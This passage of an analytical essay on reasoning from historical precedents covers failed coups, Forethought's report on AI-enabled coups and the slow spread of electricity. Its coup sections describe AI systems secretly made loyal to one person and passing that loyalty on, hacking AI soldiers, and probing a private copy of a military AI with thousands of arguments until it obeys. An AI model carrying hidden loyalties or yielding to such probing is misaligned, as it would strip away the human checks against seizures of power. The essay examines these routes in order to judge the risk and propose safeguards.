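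Another safeguard is to register predictions before reading the history, as Kokotajlo did. He gave probabilities for ten of his predictions, counting his ranking of weapons as one. By his own grading, six were right, one was probably right, one was unclear and two were wrong or nearly so. He gave an 80% chance that he would find that the Aztecs had a serious military disadvantage in information, and concluded that they did. They did not know how to fight at night, and did not appreciate cannon or boats until they had seen them in action. He also gave a 90% chance that Cortés knew much more than the Aztec leaders about earlier encounters between Europeans and Americans. He marked this as probably true, but was surprised by how good Aztec intelligence about Cortés had been from the start.

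That surprise is the main benefit of the exercise. Without the written prediction, he might have read the same pages and remembered only that the Aztecs were badly informed. His failed prediction that disease would turn out to have helped the Spaniards keep control later is useful for the same reason, although that failure happened to suit his argument.

One reader noticed that the criteria for grading the predictions were vague. Kokotajlo graded them himself, and several were predictions about what he would conclude, such as that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of success without disease. A biased reader can make such a prediction come true. It is better to predict something that another person could check, such as that at least a third of the expeditions with fewer than 1,000 men took control of the territory they attacked. It also helps to write down in advance which result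 would change the judgment about whether a difference strengthens or weakens the comparison. Someone who thinks disease did not affect the outcome in Mexico could say beforehand what kind of document would persuade them that it did.

### Reversing the sides

A quicker test is to ask whether we would accept the same reasoning if it favoured the other side. A critic might say that the conquests are weak evidence because Cortés was lucky. If the Mexica had destroyed his force in 1520, people might now cite his defeat as evidence that small forces lose. Would the critic let an opponent dismiss that defeat as bad luck? If not, the critic needs a reason to treat the two cases differently, such as evidence that Cortés's escapes were unusually narrow.

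An advocate can do the same with the evidence for each role. Someone who accepts a plausible guess about Atahualpa's state of mind as proof that small numbers helped Pizarro should also accept an equally plausible guess that small numbers made other rulers bolder. Most people won't want to accept the second guess, and the usual remedy is to doubt the first one more.

This test detects only inconsistency. Someone who accepts every plausible story, whichever side it favours, will pass it easily and still misjudge whether a difference strengthens or weakens the comparison.

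### Whether structure improves judgement

Some evidence suggests that a structured procedure improves forecasts from past cases. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Forecasts from unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, experts listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated how similar each one was and matched its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then worked out the forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

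The rise from 32% to 46% is encouraging, especially because the experts did not make the final forecast themselves. An expert who wanted a particular answer could still skew the ratings, but had to do so several steps earlier. The 60% is harder to interpret, because those experts knew more about relevant cases and might have done better under any method.

The study doesn't test the use of signs. Green and Armstrong's procedure relies on ratings of overall similarity, which are a poor guide when a difference removes a limiting cause. It may have worked because the past cases were much like the new ones, so similar conflicts mostly had similar causes. That assumption is weaker when comparing a sixteenth-century expedition with an AI system. Asking experts what role each difference plays might improve the forecasts further, or it might give them more opportunities to rationalise.

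Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999), in *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, note that many people expect to understand a situation better if they have to justify their view of it. There is substantial evidence that they often do, but by then a growing body of research had found that explaining and justifying can also make people perform worse on various tasks. Someone who has already decided whether a difference strengthens or weakens the comparison, and then has to defend that view, may simply produce a better defence of it. It is therefore safer to ask what causal role the difference plays before asking for a verdict.

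## Applying the procedure to reassuring precedents

The procedure works the same way for a precedent that ended well. We ask what produced the good outcome, and then whether AI removes that cause, leaves it unchanged or strengthens it.

The signs still show whether a difference makes the outcome more or less likely, whether or not we want that outcome. If the outcome is that an attempt to seize power fails, a minus sign means failure is less likely in the new case, which is bad news.

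AI may change the cause of the reassuring outcome in two historical precedents. The first is that attempts to seize power have often collapsed because soldiers and officials would not obey, which suggests that a would-be dictator will always need the consent of many people. The second is that electric power took about forty years to do much for factory output, which suggests that society will have decades to adjust to AI.

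### Coups that failed when people refused

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an order forbidding soldiers to obey them. Conscripts heard it on transistor radios, many refused to cooperate, and the revolt collapsed within days. In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Large crowds stood outside the building, commanders of elite units declined to attack it, and the coup was over in three days.

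Officials can also refuse to cooperate with a coup. When Wolfgang Kapp took over Berlin with a paramilitary force in March 1920, senior civil servants ignored his orders and officials at the central bank would not give him money. Workers across Germany went on strike, and Kapp gave up within five days. But he had been able to enter the city because army commanders refused to fire on his troops. Refusing to obey the plotters makes a coup more likely to fail, while refusing to defend the government makes it less likely to fail, so the causal model needs a separate entry for each kind of refusal.

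These cases show that refusal can matter, but to know how often it does, we also need to count the attempts that succeeded. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, puts the number of successful coups between 1950 and 2010 at over 200. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts in the same period, so roughly half failed.

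### Whether refusal was what stopped them

Davidson and his co-authors write that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. One case they cite is the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line then carried out the order.

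Nixon still got the dismissal he wanted that night, but the two refusals turned it into a public scandal. Congress moved towards impeachment, a new prosecutor took over, the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes, and he resigned the following August. The refusals helped by raising an alarm that other institutions acted on. The case also wasn't a coup attempt, so it is only indirect evidence about coups.

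Some of the report's other examples suggest that plotters need very little obedience. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. The coups succeeded because almost everyone else in those armies stood aside. Forethought lists several reasons why soldiers might do so, including fear of bloodshed, confusion about what is happening until it is too late, and a belief that the coup has popular support.

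In *Seizing Power* (2014), which the report cites, Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination problem. Soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side without fighting one another, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. This fits Algiers, where de Gaulle used a broadcast to tell the conscripts what to do, so each knew that the others had heard it too.

The need for accomplices barely constrains coup plotters in many countries, since most can find ten willing soldiers. How they expect the rest of the army to react matters more. According to the report, coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

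The report also cites a coup in Gabon, in which about 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba. It dates the coup to 1963 and counts it as a success, but the coup took place in February 1964, and French troops restored M'ba within about two days. Gabon's own army did not save him, so the case is better evidence about foreign intervention as a check than about refusal.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

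Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. The report's central argument is that advanced AI could make these people unnecessary. If AI systems could do all this work, and someone built them to obey one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's consent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly insist that military and government AI systems follow his orders. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him and have them pass that loyalty on to the systems they help design, including military ones. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The first two depend on governments and armies using such systems, and all three require AI well beyond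 what existed when the report appeared in April 2025.

To tell whether a difference strengthens or weakens the comparison, we can take the roles that people played in the precedents one at a time. Replacing accomplices with AI can matter even if a coup needs only ten of them, because a plotter has to sound people out and any of them might report him. Someone with loyal AI systems need not tell anyone. Forethought makes a similar point about private armies, which are slow to build and hard to hide because so many people have to work on them. Replacing accomplices therefore makes failure somewhat less likely.

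Replacing the rest of the army could have a much larger effect. If those soldiers are machines that obey the plotter, nobody is left to resist him. He may not even need to control them. The report suggests he could keep them from intervening by hacking them or using a flaw in the chain of command. The coups in Dahomey and Ghana show how much a small force can do when nobody else intervenes.

The difference can also work in the other direction, because soldiers carry out coups as well as prevent them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik found that most dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means lost it to insiders. Generals could not recruit an AI that obeyed only the lawful government. Replacing soldiers with AI might then make a coup by generals more likely to fail, but a seizure of power by the head of state more likely to succeed. We have to specify which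 outcome we mean before we can say whether the difference strengthens or weakens the comparison.

### Whether AI systems could refuse

The argument so far assumes that AI soldiers would obey, but whether they would depends on how their developers train them. The report recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. If this worked reliably, an AI army could be a better check than a human one.

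It is hard to decide what such a system should do when the law is unclear, for example when two authorities each claim to be the legitimate government. Developers might avoid the problem by training systems to follow the letter of the law. A leader could then look for a loophole that human officers would not have taken seriously. With enough computing power, he could search systematically for an argument that works. A plotter gets perhaps one chance to persuade a human colonel, who may report him, but someone with a private copy of a military AI system could try thousands of arguments on it without anyone finding out.

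Copies of one system also tend to refuse or obey together. Suppose a coup needs five army units and fails if any of them refuses. If each of five human commanders has an independent 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all five obey is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If all five units run the same AI system, and it has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 80%. The system would need a 67% chance of refusing to be as good a check as the five commanders. (Real commanders are not independent, because each watches what the others do, so the true gap would be smaller.)

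By the same calculation, AI could improve on the precedent. A system that refused 95% of the time would let the coup go ahead only 5% of the time. Buying military AI from several independent developers, as Forethought recommends, would also help, since one weakness would be less likely to affect every unit. This would be a version of what political scientists call counterbalancing, the long-standing practice among rulers of keeping separate armed forces that can check one another.

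A refusal also has less effect if nobody hears about it. Nixon's attorney general resigned in public, but a system that only declines an order leaves the leader free to reword it or try another system. To do what those officials did, AI systems would have to keep records of the orders they decline, which courts, legislators or auditors could see.

### Checks that would remain

A leader who replaced his soldiers would still face courts, a legislature, the press and possibly a general strike. But these checks also depend partly on his needing people who could refuse to cooperate. A court can declare a seizure of power illegal, but it relies on police or soldiers to enforce its ruling. Strikes work only while the economy needs the strikers, and according to the report, AI workers could take their place.

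Other checks depend less on the leader's own people. Foreign governments could intervene, as France did in Gabon, though they might hesitate if the leader's AI gave him a large military advantage. Rival organisations with equally capable AI could resist him. The report accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. It also proposes giving autonomous weapons a remote off switch that people control and that doesn't rely on the AI's own judgement.

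Failed coups are good evidence that a leader who needs many people can fail if they refuse, but much weaker evidence that a leader who doesn't need them would fail. Anyone who argues that AI-enabled coups will fail in that situation has to rely on the remaining checks, or on AI systems that refuse, and the precedents contain little evidence about either.

### How long electricity took to raise output

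Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made the electrification precedent well known. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) addressed why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly at the time, even as computers and other inventions spread. He argued that the same thing had happened with electricity. In a longer version of the paper, David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

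The electric light bulb dates from 1879, and by 1881 there were generating stations in New York and London. But *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which summarises David's figures, says that at the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. According to Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018), the economist Chad Syverson noted that at least half of American factories had no electricity until 1919. Manufacturing productivity growth rose sharply in the 1920s.

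The length of the delay depends on the starting date. It is forty years from the light bulb to 1919, but only about thirty from the first working AC motor, where Syverson starts. He also pointed out that computers did not spread through American businesses until the 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. "Decades" is a fair description of each delay, but forty years is not a constant for new technologies in general.

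### Three causes of the delay

The outcome here is that a new technology takes decades to raise output much. Anything that slowed factories down was an enabling cause of this outcome, even though it was an obstacle for their owners. If AI removes such an obstacle, the difference gets a minus sign, because it makes a long delay less likely.

The most obvious obstacle was physical. Factories could not use electric power until somebody generated it nearby and ran wires to them, and an owner with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it. Many owners waited until their old equipment wore out.

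Factory design was a separate obstacle. History News Network explains that a steam-powered factory ran on a single huge engine, with drive belts that all turned at the same speed and several floors stacked around it, so the power source determined how work moved through the building. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that many early adopters replaced the central steam engine with a central electric motor and kept the same layout. The larger gains came after firms redesigned production. With a small motor on each machine, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest.

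People also had to learn to do this. Engineers and architects needed experience designing the new factories, managers had to schedule work differently, and workers had to get used to machines they controlled individually.

Removing one obstacle may not shorten the delay if another is being overcome at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that wiring takes 20 years, and then redesign and learning happen at the same time, taking 15 years each. The total delay is 35 years. Without the wiring, it would be 15 years. But if redesign took no time, the delay would still be 35 years, because learning would still take 15.

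The history gives some support to this order. A factory needed electricity before it could put a motor on every machine, so the wiring had to come first. Factories that merely replaced one engine with one motor gained little, so wiring was not enough. Redesign is harder to separate from learning, since people learned largely by redesigning factories and seeing what worked.

### AI runs on existing networks

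The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have profound effects but to spread slowly. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. A discussion published by O'Reilly describes the last stage as the slowest.

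AI does not need anything like the wiring of factories. A company can release a new system over the internet, and hundreds of millions of people can use it the same day. Developers still have to build data centres, but each customer doesn't need its own. This difference has a minus sign because it removes one cause of the long delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but say that instant access has probably made the spread of AI only "slightly faster", because most of the delay comes after people get access. They distinguish deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a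 diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

The ChatGPT example is weaker than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to them automatically. If the obstacle had been people's slowness to change how they worked, automatic switching could not have removed it so quickly. The doctor example is better evidence of a lasting obstacle, because a doctor who relies on a chatbot's diagnosis has to consider professional rules and the risk of a lawsuit.

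*The Shift to Agentic AI*, which studies how people use OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gives a reason to expect a larger effect. Electrification often required firms to redesign buildings and replace expensive machinery, but a firm can try a new way of working with AI at relatively low cost and go back if it fails. Existing networks would then shorten the redesign stage as well as remove the wiring stage. This is plausible for office work, but a hospital or factory would still have to change things that software can't change.

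### AI may do some of the reorganizing itself

An AI system might be able to plan a better factory, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that highly capable systems could adapt to different organisations, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. If so, AI would shorten the delay from redesign and learning, so this difference would also have a minus sign.

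*Position* (2026), by contrast, rejects the argument that today's limits are temporary, as electricity's were, on the grounds that better AI shifts the organisational obstacles rather than removing them. As AI becomes able to do more, people have to use judgement to decide which tasks to give it. This is a possible route with a plus sign, because if every new model makes a firm reconsider how it works, rapid progress could keep the firm in the learning stage for longer.

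Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on obstacles outside the technology. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also say that the parts of a job AI speeds up are often not the slow parts, because earlier technologies have already sped up whatever was easy. In legal work, faster drafting may just lead both sides to file more documents, without producing much of value.

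Reorganizing a firm involves several jobs, and AI may not help equally with all of them. AI could plausibly work out a better way to process insurance claims. Persuading the staff to adopt it is harder, and getting a regulator's permission may be harder still. The difference therefore weakens the comparison where firms are slow because they don't know what to change. It has almost no effect where they know what to change and are waiting for permission, because a better plan would not shorten the wait. Anyone who claims that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around the wait has to explain how. Otherwise they are only repeating that AI is different, which could be said against any precedent.

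The rapid rise in the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads suggests that work inside a firm can change very quickly. But Anthropic is close to a best case for such change, because its staff build the tool, understand it unusually well and need few outside permissions to use it. The figures also measure who leads the work, not how much more the company produces. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, so the figures are relevant to their forecast but don't refute it.

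### Two readings of the 2026 data

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by 2026 AI had spread far faster than electricity did, that its effects on particular tasks varied widely with the circumstances, and that no effect on the whole economy had appeared. It concludes that the data are consistent with either fast or slow change.

On the faster reading, quick adoption shows that the barriers are lower than they were for electricity, and the gains are missing because firms are still preparing for them. Measured productivity can fall during this preparation and rise afterward, a pattern economists call a productivity J-curve. For example, a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a week. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work for a year, so output falls to 90 and productivity appears to drop by 10%. The new system then lets the same 100 workers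 make 120 units a week. Anyone who measured productivity only during the first year would conclude that the technology had made the firm less productive.

Some people think the rise has already begun, as the title of *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* suggests. The paper recalls a disagreement between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon about productivity growth in the 2020s. For Brynjolfsson's optimistic forecast to be right, American productivity growth would have to rise by more than 60%, from an average of 1.1% a year in the 2010s to about 1.8%. Even if growth reaches that level, we would need evidence that AI caused the increase.

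On the slower reading, many people use AI, but for little of their work. Narayanan illustrates this in slides for the World Bank with some older figures, in which about 40% of American adults were using generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25% during the hours when people used AI. An effect near the bottom of that range would be very hard to see in national statistics. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly found modest effects in surveys and administrative records, but larger ones in experiments. It attributes the gap partly to the need for training and to company policies that delay or restrict use.

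The absence of an aggregate effect doesn't help much in choosing between these readings. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so 2026 is only the fourth year after its release, just as 1883 was the fourth year after the light bulb. We would expect to see little effect this early whether the full delay is ten years or forty. The data do count against the idea that existing systems would transform the economy almost at once.

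Better evidence would come from the firms that reorganised first. If they are pulling ahead of firms that only bought the same tools, the faster reading gains support, and we could ask how long reorganising took. If they are not, the obstacles probably lie outside the firm. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) treats technical capability, commercial scale and changes in the labour market as distinct stages, and a count of users measures none of them very well.

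For now, electrification is still a reason to expect some delay, because organisations have to change before they gain much from AI. But it gives little reason to expect a delay of forty years, because one cause of the original delay has largely gone and AI may weaken the others, at least where firms are free to reorganise.

### A worksheet

The steps below apply the procedure to the coup precedent, assuming the head of state is the person trying to seize power.

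| Step | Answer for the coup precedent |
|---|---|
| State the outcome | A head of state tries to seize unlawful power, and the attempt fails |
| List what helped and hindered it | Soldiers and officials refused to take part, resisted or raised the alarm; other soldiers sometimes stood aside |
| Check the evidence for each role | Good for refusal in Algiers and Moscow; in Watergate, refusal worked by alerting others |
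| Name one difference | AI systems that obey the leader replace soldiers and officials |
| Read the sign | Minus: failure becomes less likely |
| Ask whether the factor was slack | The need for accomplices often was; the need for everyone else to stand aside was not |
| Look for opposing routes | Generals could not recruit the machines, but this protects the leader and does not restrain him |
| Ask what could reverse the sign | AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders and report them |
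| Ask whether the mechanism still operates | Yes, while the leader needs people; much less once he does not |
| Look for new causes | Hacking and secret loyalties help him; activity logs and off switches hinder him |
| Combine without counting twice | Courts need people to enforce their rulings, so they are partly the same check as refusal |
| State the conclusion | The precedent is reassuring only while the leader depends on people, or on AI systems that can refuse him |
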